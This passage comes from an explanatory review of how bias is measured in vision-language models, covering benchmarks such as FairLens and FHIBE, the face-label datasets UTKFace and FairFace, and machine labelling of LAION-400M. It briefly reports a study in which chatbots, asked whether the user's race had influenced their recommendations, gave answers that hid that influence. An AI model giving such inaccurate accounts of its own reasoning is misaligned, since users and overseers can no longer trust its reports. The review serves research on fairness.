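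Chen and colleagues use a stricter remedy, scoring a model separately on images alone, images with uninformative text, and images with text that supplies the answer. They then take the harmonic mean of the three scores, which is pulled towards the lowest. A model that always answered "Unknown" would score 100%, 100% and 0%, giving an ordinary average of 67% but a harmonic mean of zero.

Models can learn to do both. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 91%, 94% and 86% on the three parts of MultiBBQ. Larger models also seem to abstain correctly more often. With images alone, the share of correct abstentions rose from 15% for the smallest version of Qwen2.5-VL (3 billion parameters) to 85% for the largest (72 billion). The open models in FairLens have at most 19 billion parameters, so their results may be a poor guide to larger ones. GPT-5.2, the only commercial model FairLens tested, is no longer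 OpenAI's latest.

Khazaie and colleagues propose prompts that encourage models to abstain, and training that contrasts stereotyped answers with "Cannot tell". Simple instructions may not be enough, since in MultiBBQ, telling models to be fair or to reason step by step had limited and inconsistent effects and sometimes made bias worse.

### Who judges the free text?

FairLens scores open-ended answers with a language model, which extracts the opinions in each answer and flags those that show bias about gender, race or similar attributes. GPT-5.2 has the lowest rate, 1.8%, but its caution may have helped, because a refusal contains no opinion to flag. The same caution probably lowered its hiring score.

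Several of the questions also have answers that are hard to judge. One asks what concerns a security officer might incorrectly have about the person pictured. A model that mentions racial prejudice is describing a bias without necessarily expressing one, and an automated judge could confuse the two. Khazaie and colleagues include such questions because they bring out reasoning about appearance even in models that abstain on the multiple-choice questions. InternVL3, for example, had a soundness of 88.1%, but the judge flagged 10% of its free text.

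The researchers list their reliance on the judge as a limitation but report no comparison with human ratings. *Bias in the Picture*, a benchmark with 1,343 pairs of news images and questions, also used a language model as judge but added human verification. Without such a check, the free-text rates are better for roughly comparing models than for estimating how often each one expresses bias.

In hiring, the judge flagged 18.6% of answers about men and 15.1% of answers about women. It also flagged 21.5% of answers about "senior" people, who in this sample are all aged 60 to 65, and 15.8% of answers about people under 30. These rates don't show whether the flagged remarks were favourable or hostile, so they can't establish which group the models treated worse.

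### Where UTKFace's labels come from

Khazaie and colleagues write that they used the labels supplied with UTKFace and did not infer any themselves, but the supplied labels were also inferred. AICIP, the research group behind UTKFace, explains on the dataset's web page that an algorithm called DEX estimated each person's age, gender and race, and a human annotator then checked the estimates. The images came from the internet, and none of the labels came from the people pictured.

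*IMDB-WIKI* describes DEX as a method for estimating how old a person looks, trained partly on photographs of celebrities. It offers models for age and gender but lists none for race, so it is unclear how UTKFace got its race labels or how much of that labeling the annotator did.

*Age Progression/Regression by Conditional Adversarial Autoencoder* (Zhang, Song and Qi, 2017), which introduced the dataset, doesn't settle this. It describes collecting faces by searching for phrases such as "15 years old" and taking age and gender from the caption or an age estimator. It doesn't describe any race labels, and its set of 10,670 images is only about half the size of the released dataset.

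FairLens's categories are also coarse. Gender is male or female, and race is White, Black, Asian, Indian or "Other", which includes Hispanic and Middle Eastern people. In GRAS, models associated negative traits with Middle Eastern faces more consistently than with those of any other racial group. FairLens couldn't detect such a pattern, because it places those faces in a mixed group of 83.

Wrong labels can hide a disparity. Suppose the true adverse rates are 1% and 3% in two groups of equal size, and 10% of the people in each group are labelled as members of the other. The measured rates would be 1.2% and 2.8%, so the gap would shrink from 2 percentage points to 1.6. Errors that follow a pattern, such as mislabelling women with short hair, could shrink a gap or create one.

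Khazaie and colleagues warn in the dataset's documentation that the labels are not verified identities. They add that their questions work with any labelled collection of faces, so a tester could replace UTKFace with a better one.

Only the comparisons between groups depend on UTKFace's race and gender labels. Soundness and the overall association rate depend on the question and the answer, regardless of who is pictured. The finding that models judge people when they should abstain would therefore hold even if many of the labels were wrong. A tester could also check for the same failure using photographs without group labels.

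## Can bias be measured without asking about the person pictured?

If a model declines to judge strangers, testers have few answers to compare. Hirota and colleagues measured how often models decline, and in August 2026 they published a method that avoids the problem by asking about something other than the person pictured.

### How often models refuse

The researchers drew 300 prompts at random from each of four benchmarks that ask models to judge people. SBBench, for example, shows several people and asks questions such as "Who is more intelligent?" Human checkers then decided which responses were refusals.

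| Benchmark | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | GPT-5 | Qwen2.5-VL-32B | Gemma3-27B | InternVL3.5-38B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| SBBench | 100% | 83% | 90% | 80% | 80% |
| ModScan | 98% | 49% | 94% | 61% | 63% |
| VLA-gender | 98% | 97% | 90% | 86% | 71% |
| Pairs | 81% | 52% | 35% | 41% | 61% |

A refusal rate of 98% leaves about six usable answers out of 300. Those six are also a poor sample, because they probably come from the mildest questions.

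The checkers counted any response that couldn't be used to compare groups as a refusal, including "Unsure". The table therefore combines refusals with abstentions, and abstaining is the right response to a question about which stranger is more intelligent. The table shows how little usable data these benchmarks now produce, but not how often safety training blocks a request. The problem also affects the open model Qwen2.5-VL, which gave unusable responses more often than the commercial model GPT-5 on two of the four benchmarks.

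Some benchmarks avoid refusals by asking the model to describe the picture, but then differences between the scenes can look like differences in how the model treats people.

### The photograph as background information

Hirota and colleagues' method has four steps:

1. The tester attaches a photograph of a face and writes "I've attached my photo", as if the person pictured were the user.
2. In the same message, the tester asks for something that has nothing to do with the photograph.
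3. The tester repeats this with photographs of people from other groups. In a comparison of men and women, both sets have the same mix of races and ages.
4. The tester checks whether the outputs differ between the groups.

The method assumes that an unbiased model's answers to such requests won't depend on the user's gender or race. The researchers tried it with three tasks.

The story-writing task uses 500 photographs per group, and the model writes up to 250 words about an imaginary person. The prompt asks for the character's job, gender, race, age, economic situation, education, favourite subject, family situation and personality. A second model, Qwen3-32B, extracts all of these details except gender, race and age from each story.

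In the term explanation task, the model explains a college-level term, such as "eigenvalue" or "magical realism", to the user in three to five sentences. The task uses 20 terms from each of six fields and 100 photographs per group. Qwen3-32B reads one explanation for each group and picks the most technical one. Its choices matched those of human judges on 97 of 100 pairs.

In the exam task, the model answers 100 multiple-choice questions in each of six college subjects, and the researchers compare its accuracy between groups.

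The five models in the table refused none of the prompts sampled from these tasks.

### Total variation distance

Total variation distance measures how far apart two distributions are. Here it compares each group's actual share of something, such as the stories about nurses, with an equal share:

distance = ½ × the sum over all groups of |actual share − equal share|

score = 100 × distance ÷ (1 − 1/number of groups)

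The division puts the score on a scale from 0 to 100 however many groups there are. Suppose a model writes 500 stories for women and 500 for men, and these jobs appear in them:

| Character's job | Stories for women | Stories for men | Shares | Score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Nurse | 30 | 10 | 75% and 25% | 50 |
| Mechanic | 4 | 16 | 20% and 80% | 60 |
| Teacher | 40 | 40 | 50% and 50% | 0 |

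For nurses, the distance is ½ × (|0.75 − 0.5| + |0.25 − 0.5|) = 0.25. Dividing by 1 − ½ gives 0.5, or a score of 50. With two groups, the score is the difference between their shares in percentage points.

The researchers average the scores of the jobs, which gives about 37 here. They do the same for the other details, then average the category scores. A rare job counts as much as a common one, and the published formula sets no minimum number of stories per job. If just one story featured an astronaut, that job would score 100 and raise the average from 37 to 53.

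Even an unbiased model would score above zero. If chance alone decided which users got which jobs, a job that appeared in ten stories would score about 25 on average, and one that appeared in 100 stories about 8. With seven racial groups, the job in 100 stories would score about 11. A model that invents more varied jobs could therefore score higher simply because each job appears in fewer stories. Testers could estimate the effect of chance by shuffling the group labels among the stories and recalculating the score.

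### Results for 20 models

The researchers tested 16 open models and four commercial ones. The table gives the gender and race scores of eight of them.

| Model | Stories, gender | Explanations, gender | Exams, gender | Stories, race | Explanations, race | Exams, race |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14.33 | 4.91 | 1.10 | 19.50 | 4.91 | 0.86 |
| GPT-5 | 14.53 | 3.59 | 0.50 | 16.80 | 4.61 | 0.36 |
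| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 21.57 | 3.36 | 1.27 | 17.67 | 3.75 | 0.64 |
| Gemma3-27B | 21.64 | 11.64 | 1.43 | 23.70 | 5.87 | 1.20 |
| GPT-4o | 26.29 | 6.88 | 1.47 | 21.19 | 3.90 | 0.99 |
| Molmo-7B | 26.98 | 2.76 | 3.44 | 24.57 | 5.08 | 2.98 |
| InternVL3-14B | 37.57 | 14.41 | 1.63 | 24.52 | 6.37 | 0.92 |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 48.03 | 2.85 | 1.36 | 26.49 | 4.26 | 0.93 |

For gender, a story score of 14.53 means an average split of about 57 to 43 between the two groups, and a score of 48.03 means a split of about 74 to 26. On jobs alone, InternVL3.5-14B scored 71.67, or a split of about 86 to 14.

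The direction of the differences is better evidence of bias than their size, because random differences would not consistently match stereotypes. Mechanics and software developers appeared more often in stories for men, and nurses in stories for women. Health workers were more common in stories for Black users, and lawyers in stories for White users. In one pair of GPT-4o's stories, the White user's character was middle-class and the Black user's was poor, but the reported averages leave out economic situation, so they don't show how common that pattern was.

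In the explanation task, most gender scores are close to what chance would produce. With 20 terms and 100 photographs per group, each field has about 2,000 comparisons. If a coin toss decided each one, the score would still be about 2. Of the 20 models, 15 scored below 4. InternVL3-14B, Gemma3-27B and Qwen2.5-VL-32B scored above 10, which is much harder to attribute to chance. These three models tended to give men the more technical explanations, particularly in science subjects.

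The paper illustrates this pattern with a figure of 90% for men in computer science. This can't be men's share of the more technical explanations, because that share would give a score of 80 and the highest score in the field was 17.54. It may mean that 18 of the 20 models favoured men.

Exam scores were much lower. For two groups, the exam score is the difference in accuracy divided by the sum of the two accuracies, expressed as a percentage. A model that gets 91% right for men and 89% for women scores 1.1. If GPT-5 got about 90% right, its score of 0.50 would mean a gap of about one question in a hundred.

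Hirota and colleagues conclude that bias grows as tasks become more open-ended, because the average score was 27.23 for stories, 4.67 for explanations and 1.48 for exams. The three scores aren't comparable enough to support this. A single story can give a job a score of 100, while an exam score could only reach 100 if a model got every question wrong for one group. The exam formula also gives weaker models higher bias scores for the same gap in accuracy. For example, a model with accuracies of 41% and 39% would score 2.5 for a gap of two points. This may explain part of the strong link the researchers found between higher general ability and lower exam bias.

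Comparisons within a task are safer. On stories, the commercial models averaged 18.99 and the open models 29.29, although three open models had lower gender scores than GPT-4o. Safety training doesn't fully explain the difference, because Gemma3's developers also report using it, and its 12-billion-parameter version scored 42.66 for gender. The researchers suggest that continuous monitoring and repeated updates help commercial developers reduce bias. This is a plausible guess, but the study covers only four commercial models from two companies and can't separate the effects of monitoring from those of training data or model size.

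A low score on one task is weak evidence of a low score on another. InternVL3.5-14B had the worst gender score on stories but one of the lower scores on explanations, while its predecessor, InternVL3-14B, had the worst score on explanations. A developer would therefore need to test a model on the task that the product will perform.

Telling a model not to judge people by their appearance had little effect. It lowered Qwen2.5-VL-7B's gender score on stories from 27.32 to 25.22.

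### Newer models

OpenAI and Anthropic have released newer models since these scores were measured. For its newer models, OpenAI reports results from a related test that uses names instead of photographs. A user writes "Hi, I'm Ashley" or "Hi, I'm Brian" and then makes a request, such as "Write a fairytale." GPT-4o rates whether the responses differ in ways that reflect harmful stereotypes. The test has more than 600 prompts, chosen because an older model, GPT-4o mini, gave biased responses to them.

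OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5 performed about as well as GPT-5.1 on this test, and within the margin of error of GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. This suggests that progress had levelled off across those versions. OpenAI also ran the test on GPT-5.6.

A test with names can't show how a model responds to a face. OpenAI's *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT*, which describes the company's earlier study of names, lists the restriction to text as a limitation. Hirota and colleagues found some evidence that photographs have a stronger effect than text. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 27.32 for gender on stories when given photographs, while the text-only Qwen2.5-7B scored 21.43 when told the user's gender in words. Because the models differ, the gap may not come from the photographs. Giving both kinds of cue to the same vision-language model would be a better test.

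### Could the differences be what users want?

Hirota and colleagues accept that a user who attaches a photograph of themselves might enjoy a story about a character who looks like them. They therefore leave the character's gender, race and age out of the score and count only details such as jobs and education.

The researchers argue that a face shows nothing about what someone knows or prefers, so a model that gives men more technical explanations than women must be relying on a stereotype. They support this with counterfactual fairness, the principle that a decision is fair if it would have been the same had the person belonged to another group.

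This argument is convincing for many uses. A woman who asks about eigenvalues has given no sign that she needs a simpler answer than a man does. But the researchers didn't test age, because a simpler explanation is reasonable for a child. They therefore accept some guesses about what a person knows based on appearance, and their argument depends on gender and race being poor grounds for such guesses.

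The wording of the prompt also weakens the argument. The explanation task requires the model to teach the term "so that I can understand it", and the photograph is the only information about the speaker. The prompt therefore encourages the model to adapt its explanation to the person pictured, though adapting to a stereotype would still be a bad response. Repeating the test without that phrase would show how much the phrase affects the results.

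The story task has a different problem, because a model can score high without assuming anything about the user's own job. It may match the character's gender to the user's, which the researchers allow, and then give female characters stereotypically female jobs. A model that ignored the photograph would score close to zero, apart from chance, even if every woman in its stories was a nurse. Comparing only stories whose characters have the same gender would help separate the user's influence from the character's.

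Users can differ in expression and clothing as well as demographic appearance, as in the GRAS photographs, although Hirota and colleagues write that only demographic appearance differs. Close-up faces reduce the influence of the background but do not remove differences in expression or clothing.

The researchers tried to show that backgrounds matter little by switching from close-up faces to everyday scenes and measuring how much a model's vocabulary changed. The vocabulary changed less when the model wrote stories than when it described the images. This is weak support, since descriptions should change with the scene. A stronger test would use images of the same person against different backgrounds.

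Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues (2024), in *Stereotype or Personalization?*, studied the same question in text. They sent about 120,000 requests to seven chatbots, asking them to recommend American universities or neighbourhoods. Some requests stated the user's race, for example "keep in mind, I am Black". Others only hinted at it, through dialect or a mention of something associated with a racial group, and the rest gave no indication of race.

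When users stated their race, the chatbots recommended places with more people of that race, though recommendations for White users hardly changed. Kantharuban and colleagues treat this as personalisation the user invited. The chatbots did the same to a lesser extent when a request mentioned something associated with a race, although the user hadn't asked for this. The user's dialect had a minimal effect.

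A photograph introduced with "I've attached my photo" falls between the two. The user has deliberately revealed their appearance but hasn't asked the model to take it into account. The case for ignoring the photograph is strong if the user wants a story or an answer to an exam question, but it would be weaker for a question about hairstyles.

Even when users invite personalisation, it can serve them badly. When users said they were Black, the neighbourhoods that Llama 3.1 70B recommended contained only 7.8% of the Black residents of the cities in the test, while those that Gemini 1.5 Pro recommended contained more than half.

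Ignoring race isn't necessarily neutral. Users who gave no clue to their race got recommendations much like those for White users. A model that gives everyone the same answers, and so meets Hirota and colleagues' definition of an unbiased model, could therefore still suit one group better than the others.

### Does the method avoid inference?

The tester never asks who is in the photograph, and the model doesn't have to label that person. But if the model's outputs differ by gender or race, it must be responding to features of the photographs that correlate with those attributes. The method detects this inference through its effects but doesn't prevent it.

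A model's output can also reveal what it inferred from a user's face. This happens when the model matches the gender or race of the characters in its stories to the user's. Even a character's job can be a clue when four out of five mechanics appear in stories for men, as in the invented example.

A silent inference can be worse for the user than an open one. Someone who reads "because you are a woman" can object, but someone who gets a slightly simpler explanation has no way to know that a man would have got a different one. Asking the model about it may not help. After requesting recommendations from chatbots, Kantharuban and colleagues asked, "Did my race influence your recommendations?" and found that the answers hid the influence.

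Models may also be less cautious with photographs than with text. Hirota and colleagues note that when a prompt assigns a race and gender in text, models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet often begin with a disclaimer that they would answer as anyone would. These disclaimers did not appear with photographs.

The method complements the older benchmarks, which test how a model responds when asked to judge a person, including whether it declines. The new method tests whether a person's appearance affects the help a model gives with ordinary requests. Developers' rules against inferring sensitive attributes don't necessarily prevent this effect.

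### Where FairFace's labels come from

Hirota and colleagues group the photographs by FairFace's labels, so the guesswork they removed from the questions remains in the labels.

For *FairFace*, Kärkkäinen and Joo (2019) collected 108,501 images of faces, mostly from Flickr, and labelled them by race, gender and age group. They started with the racial categories of the US census, added subdivisions such as East and Southeast Asian, and dropped Native Americans and Pacific Islanders because they found too few examples. They counted Latino, which the census often treats as an ethnicity, as a race that people can judge from a face.

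When the first three crowdworkers all gave a face different labels, the researchers asked three more before deciding whether to discard it. They then trained a model on the labels, ran it on the same images and manually rechecked the faces where it disagreed with the workers. This probably removed many careless mistakes, but it would have missed any error that the workers and the model shared.

FACET's creators rejected race labels because a viewer can't reliably see race. Kärkkäinen and Joo rejected skin colour as a substitute because it changes with the lighting and doesn't separate East Asian faces from White ones, for example. Other researchers later added skin tone anyway, labelling it automatically in two categories, according to *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022), a survey of datasets used in fairness research.

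The way FairFace balanced races also makes the effects of race and country harder to separate. Kärkkäinen and Joo stopped sampling photographs from the United States and Europe once they had enough White faces, so White faces are more likely than others to come from those places. If clothing or image quality varies by country, a model could respond to those differences and appear to be responding to race.

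For this method, perceived labels have one advantage over self-reported ones. The model sees only a face, so a label recording how the person looks to others is closer to what the model responds to. If a man's face looks female to most people, a model may treat him as it treats women, and a self-reported label would group that response with men's, which is the wrong group for measuring the effect of appearance. But FairFace has only two genders and may leave out people who don't fit its categories, as Xiang objects, so the method's results are least informative about them. Hirota and colleagues say that testers could add groups, such as non-binary people, wherever suitable labels exist.

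## Can consent and self-reported labels replace guesswork?

FairFace and UTKFace pair guessed labels with faces of people who never agreed to take part. Sony AI built FHIBE to avoid both problems, and Xiang and colleagues published it in *Nature* in November 2025. It contains 10,318 photographs of 1,981 people from 81 countries or areas. Each person had to sign a consent form, and most of the labels are self-reported.

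The plan grew out of advice in *Ethical Considerations for Responsible Data Curation* (Andrews, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) for researchers who collect images of people. The paper favours self-reported labels partly because guessing is unreliable. In one collection it cites, annotators could not assign an age group to 40.2% of the people. Annotators are also less accurate when they label people outside their own demographic group.

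### Consent, pay and withdrawal

Sony recruited participants through data vendors. According to the *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet* (Hutiri and Hoag, 2025), which documents how the dataset was made, vendors had to tell participants that their pictures and labels would become public and that someone might misuse them, for example to make deepfakes. Participants had to be adults and, because all the documents were in English, pass a short English test. Vendors could not reward people for recruiting others or give participants more than general technical support in signing up, since either might have put pressure on them.

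Vendors had to pay at least the local minimum wage, and the median payment to the people photographed was 12 times that. Andrews and colleagues warn that money can induce people in economic need to take part, which is a concern here because 71.5% of the images come from lower-middle-income economies. But low pay would have been exploitative, and people who withdraw keep their money.

Participants can withdraw from FHIBE at any time. Sony promises to process requests within 30 days, release a new version of the dataset and tell users to delete the old one. Where possible, it replaces the withdrawn picture with one of a similar person. Sony records who downloads the dataset but does not track what they do with it, so it can't confirm that they delete the old version. Withdrawal also has no effect on software or publications that already use the data.

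Even so, this right is more meaningful than an opt-out from a scraped dataset. Andrews and colleagues point out that people whose faces were scraped may not know there is anything to opt out of.

### Pronouns and ancestry

FHIBE records pronouns instead of gender, and ancestry instead of race. In AIhub's *Interview with Alice Xiang* (2025), the project's leader explains that people usually disclose their pronouns publicly, while gender identity and sex can reveal more about their history or biology. One list in the datasheet includes gender identity and biological sex, but the detailed table of labels doesn't, so their inclusion is probably a mistake.

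Racial categories differ between countries and change over time. Someone counted as Black in the American census might be categorized differently in Brazil. Andrews and colleagues therefore suggest asking where a person's ancestors, such as great-grandparents, came from. FHIBE participants answered by choosing one or more United Nations regions. They also gave their age in years at the time of each photograph, which matters because some photographs date back to 2011.

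These choices limit what FHIBE can measure. A transgender man and a man who isn't transgender may both use "he", so a tester can't tell whether a model treats them differently. Similarly, a Black American and a White American could both report North American ancestry, depending on how far back they look, although a model may treat them very differently. FHIBE's skin-tone labels help, but they don't record race either.

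Nobody can check these self-reported labels against a photograph, so Sony trusted participants' answers instead of relying on annotators' guesses.

### Painting over bystanders

The consent forms did not cover strangers in the background. Annotators marked these people, along with private details such as licence plates, medical records, switched-on phone screens and writing on whiteboards. An image-generating model then painted over the marked areas, and staff checked the results by hand. This affected about 10% of the images. Painting over a whole body removes tattoos and clothing that blurring a face would leave visible.

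Because the edits could have made the photographs less useful for testing, Xiang and colleagues compared models' performance on the original and edited versions. They found no significant difference on four tasks, including detecting people and faces.

FHIBE publishes disability, pregnancy, height, weight, country of residence and family relationships only in aggregate. This protects participants, but it also prevents anyone from using FHIBE to test whether a model works worse for disabled people. Some of the protection is weak. The datasheet describes replacing exact GPS positions with the city and country where each picture was taken, and combining that location with a person's published nationality may often reveal where they live.

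Hutiri and Hoag state that Sony can't guarantee anonymity. Sony withholds names and email addresses, but the faces remain recognisable. Participants knew they might be identified, but their consent doesn't reduce that risk.

### The widest gaps

Xiang and colleagues used FHIBE to test existing models on eight tasks, including detecting faces, estimating poses and deciding whether two photographs show the same person. For seven of the tasks, they measured the gap between the groups with the highest and lowest median scores:

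gap = 1 − (median score of the worst group ÷ median score of the best group)

If the medians were 0.72 and 0.90, for example, the gap would be 0.2. The analysis included only groups of at least ten people and required stronger statistical evidence when there were more pairs to compare.

The widest gaps appeared between intersectional groups. Grouping people by both skin tone and ancestry revealed much wider gaps than grouping them by either alone, so testers who use skin tone as a substitute for ancestry can miss a disparity. Part of the increase may be statistical, because splitting people into more, smaller groups tends to produce more extreme medians. The stricter test removes many chance findings but does not correct the size of the remaining gaps.

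People aged 18 to 29, people with lighter skin and people of Asian ancestry appeared more often in the groups on which models performed best, while people aged 50 or over, people with darker skin and people of African ancestry appeared more often in the groups on which they performed worst. But the pattern varied between models. The face detector RetinaFace did worst on people of African ancestry who have the second-lightest skin type and use the pronoun "he". Another detector, MTCNN, did best on people with the same ancestry and skin type who use "she".

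### From a group label to a cause

Developers can use FHIBE's other annotations, such as hairstyle, pose, lighting and camera distance, to find out why a model does worse on one group.

Suppose a model divides a face into parts, such as nose, mouth and skin, and we test it on 100 younger men and 100 older men. The figures in this table are invented.

| | Younger men | Average score | Older men | Average score |
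|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Grey beard | 5 | 70% | 60 | 70% |
| No grey beard | 95 | 90% | 40 | 90% |
| All | 100 | 89% | 100 | 78% |

The model scores 11 points lower on older men overall, but it does equally well on both age groups when comparing only men with grey beards or only men without them. The whole gap exists because more of the older men have grey beards.

Real data contain many possible causes of a model's errors. Xiang and colleagues searched for them by checking which annotations predicted the errors, and also looked for labels that often occurred with low scores. The first method also helped explain why FACET and FHIBE gave opposite results on skin tone.

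The researchers found that much of the performance gap between age groups when models divide faces into parts came from poor results on people with grey or white facial hair. In face verification, three models were less accurate for people who use "she", which the researchers traced to their more varied hairstyles.

Annotations can still mislead unless someone looks at the pictures, because the same annotation can describe different things in different groups. RetinaFace detected faces less reliably among people who use "he", and a lack of visible hair helped to explain why. For these people, no visible hair often meant baldness, which made the face harder to detect. For people who use "she", it usually meant close-fitting headwear, which left the outline of the face clear and the face easy to detect.

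These explanations also rely on correlations across photographs of different people. Men with grey beards tend to have more wrinkles too, and the wrinkles could cause part of the model's difficulty.

### What FHIBE cost

Sony collected 28,703 images for about $308,500, or $10.75 each. Quality checks, legal services and a data platform added about $450,000. Sony released only 10,318 of the images, so the total comes to about $74 per published image, not counting the work of the 25 researchers, engineers and managers involved. For comparison, Xiang and colleagues cite a collection of object photographs that cost $1.08 per image.

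The project rejected many images because of its ethical requirements. The researchers excluded 6,868 images for poor quality or for not following the instructions, and another 5,855 for problems with consent or copyright forms. They later removed 3,848 because they suspected the person who submitted the image was not the person in it.

Automated searches led to the removal of only 321 of those suspicious images. Manual checks identified the rest, for example through landmarks that contradicted the stated location. After these removals, staff searched online for pictures of 400 randomly chosen participants and found matches for 14. At that rate, searching for the remaining participants would turn up more than 50 others. FHIBE may therefore include some people who never agreed to take part, although the matches don't prove fraud, since people also post their own pictures.

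Xiang and colleagues suspect that their ethical choices attracted fraud. Vendors paid more for groups that were hard to recruit, such as older people, which gave cheats a reason to submit pictures of them. Removing the suspicious images changed the balance of the dataset, because those images were more likely to show older people and people with lighter skin.

### Who and what is missing

Africa accounts for 44.7% of FHIBE's images and Asia and Oceania for 40.6%, but Europe for only 4.4%, or about 450 images. This corrects for the shortage of African images in older datasets, but leaves few for testing how well a model works in Europe. Many intersectional groups are also very small. The median group has nine images, and several of them may show the same person.

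FHIBE includes no images of children, because the researchers judged that the privacy problems outweighed the benefits. Developers of cameras or apps for children would need other test data.

The photographs are also easier than many that models encounter in use, because people tend to stand close to the camera and near the centre of the picture. Xiang and colleagues think this partly explains why models did better on FHIBE than on scraped datasets in many tasks. A good score on FHIBE may therefore overstate how well a model handles a crowded street. Scraped datasets show more varied scenes partly because their collectors did not have to ask the people pictured for consent.

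### Casual Conversations

Meta had already published two consent-based datasets of people talking to a camera. *Towards Measuring Fairness in AI* (Hazirbas, Bitton and colleagues, 2021) introduced the first, and *The Casual Conversations v2 Dataset* (Porgali, Albiero and colleagues, 2023) introduced the second. The last row of the table gives a measure of visual variety that Xiang and colleagues calculated, on which FACET scores 93.5.

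| | Casual Conversations v1 | Casual Conversations v2 | FHIBE |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 3,011 | 5,567 | 1,981 |
| Material | 45,186 videos | 26,467 videos | 10,318 photographs |
| Location | Five US cities | Seven countries | 81 countries or areas |
| Main self-reported traits | Age, gender | Age, gender, disability, language | Age, pronouns, ancestry, skin tone |
| Source of skin-tone labels | Annotators | Annotators | Participants |
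| Visual variety | 28.7 | 41.9 | 69.6 |

Both Meta datasets include sound, which FHIBE lacks, and the second covers more people. Porgali and colleagues let participants skip any personal question and withdraw at any time. Unlike FHIBE, their dataset gives testers disability labels. But the videos mostly show heads and shoulders indoors and have no outlines or marked body positions, so they are unsuitable for tasks such as estimating poses.

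Hazirbas and colleagues used the first version's labels to examine the five winning entries in a deepfake detection competition, and all five performed poorly on fake videos of people with darker skin.

Labels that people gave willingly can still be used to score a model's guesses about personal traits. *Demographic and Linguistic Bias Evaluation in Omnimodal Language Models* (Elobaid, 2026) used both datasets to test four models this way. On images from the second version, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash got gender right 97.5% of the time and country 83.2% of the time, compared with about 14% for a random choice among seven countries. The images were not cropped, so rooms and streets may have helped the model identify the country.

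None of the four models refused to guess from an image. Elobaid wanted to compare accuracy between groups, which fits the purpose participants had agreed to. But someone who wants to profile strangers could use the same results to choose a model. FHIBE's terms forbid inferring people's sensitive traits, though participants have to rely on users to comply.

### Labelling 200 million people by machine

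FHIBE can reveal that a model is biased, but not whether the model learned the bias from its training data. To find that out, researchers have to examine the training data, which may contain hundreds of millions of pictures of people they can't ask about their sensitive attributes.

In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) used software to label people in the dataset, a list of about 400 million captioned web images that developers have used to train versions of CLIP. The software drew 276.8 million boxes around people and labelled perceived gender and race in the 199.9 million that were large enough to judge.

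To build the gender classifier, the researchers used three vision-language models to label three million boxes as "female", "male", "mixed" or "unclear". They then trained a smaller model on 100,000 examples, mostly ones to which all three models gave the same label. For race, they searched for captions containing words linked to each group, such as the names of countries, and then kept examples to which the three models gave the same label.

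The gender classifier matched 97.2% of its test labels and the race classifier 87.4%. These figures overstate the accuracy of both, because the test labels also came from the three models and left out most cases where the models disagreed.

A check against people is more informative. Two annotators labelled 648 images, and the researchers calculated Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance:

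kappa = (actual agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. For race, kappa was 0.654 between the two annotators and 0.638 on average between an annotator and the classifier. If chance agreement were 14%, a kappa of 0.65 would mean that two people gave the same label about 70% of the time.

The classifier thus agreed with annotators about as well as they agreed with each other, which supports using it to estimate how people look to others. But careful annotators disagreed so often that it would be a mistake to treat any one annotator's answer as a fact about the person.

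### What the machine labels revealed

Men appeared in about 42% of the labelled boxes and women in 35%. White people appeared in about 28%, four times as many as the next largest racial group, although the classifier marked race as unclear in more than half of the boxes.

Girrbach and colleagues then looked at images whose captions contained any of 63 words related to crime. People labelled Middle Eastern appeared in them about three times as often as expected from their share of the dataset, and people labelled Black about one and a half times as often. The count doesn't distinguish captions about suspects from those about victims or police officers. A model trained on these images and captions may still learn to associate these groups with crime.

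To link the data to models, the researchers took more than 2,000 words for kinds of people, such as "sailor". For each word, they calculated how often images captioned with it showed women rather than men. They then measured whether CLIP placed the word closer to pictures of women or of men:

CLIP's gender lean = (average similarity to women − average similarity to men) ÷ standard deviation of the similarities

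In a linear fit, the share of women and men in images captioned with a word accounted for 57% to 71% of the variation in how strongly CLIP associated words with either gender, depending on which pictures represented women and men. For two versions of Stable Diffusion, which generates images, it accounted for about 64%. If few of the images captioned "sailor" show women, the model will probably associate sailors with men.

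This is good evidence that biases in models follow patterns in their training data. The 60% to 70% figure describes how well one measure predicts the other, not how much of the bias the data cause. Testing whether the data cause the bias would require retraining a model on data with a different balance. The results for race were inconclusive because too few images paired the words with people who weren't White.

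Errors in the labels could also exaggerate the link. The researchers noticed that the gender classifier sometimes relied on clothing when most of the person was hidden. If it labelled mostly hidden nurses as female because of their uniforms, the data would look more stereotyped than they are. In the 648 images checked, no man was labelled as female and no woman as male, so this probably had little effect on the overall result.

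### When is guessing justified?

The people in LAION-400M did not agree to be labelled and will probably never find out. Girrbach and colleagues therefore provide the gender and race labels, and the classifiers that produced them, only on request and under terms of use. However, they publicly release the machine-written description of each person. Some of their examples begin by calling the person a woman, and one mentions "traditional Middle Eastern attire". Anyone could recover many of the restricted gender labels by searching these descriptions.

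Auditors could also label fewer people. A random sample of 10,000 boxes would estimate the share of men to within about one percentage point. The full dataset is useful mainly for studying rare combinations, such as women in images captioned "sailor". To study those, researchers could label only the images whose captions contain the chosen words. They could then report the result as totals, without publishing a label for each person.

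The case for guessing people's attributes is much weaker for a fairness benchmark. A test set can be small enough for researchers to ask everyone in it to report their own attributes, as FHIBE and Casual Conversations show, and participants can refuse a question or leave. Guessed labels are still useful for studying how a model responds to appearance, but researchers can collect those with consent too, by asking annotators to label the faces of volunteers.

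Consent is far harder to extend to training data. At FHIBE's average price of $10.75 per image, replacing the 107.5 million LAION-400M images that contain labelled people would cost about $1.2 billion. Andrews and colleagues acknowledge that their recommendations may not scale to datasets of that size, and suggest that organisations share the cost of smaller ones. Girrbach and colleagues labelled nearly 200 million people by machine, but they recommend that future image collections let people describe themselves wherever possible.

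## Can synthetic or edited images replace photographs of real people?

Collecting photographs with consent, as Sony did for FHIBE, is expensive, and generating images is cheaper. A tester can ask an image generator for "an Asian female doctor" and get a picture of someone who doesn't exist. The tester can also have an image editor change only the face in a photograph of a doctor's office, creating versions that show men and women of different apparent races in the same setting.

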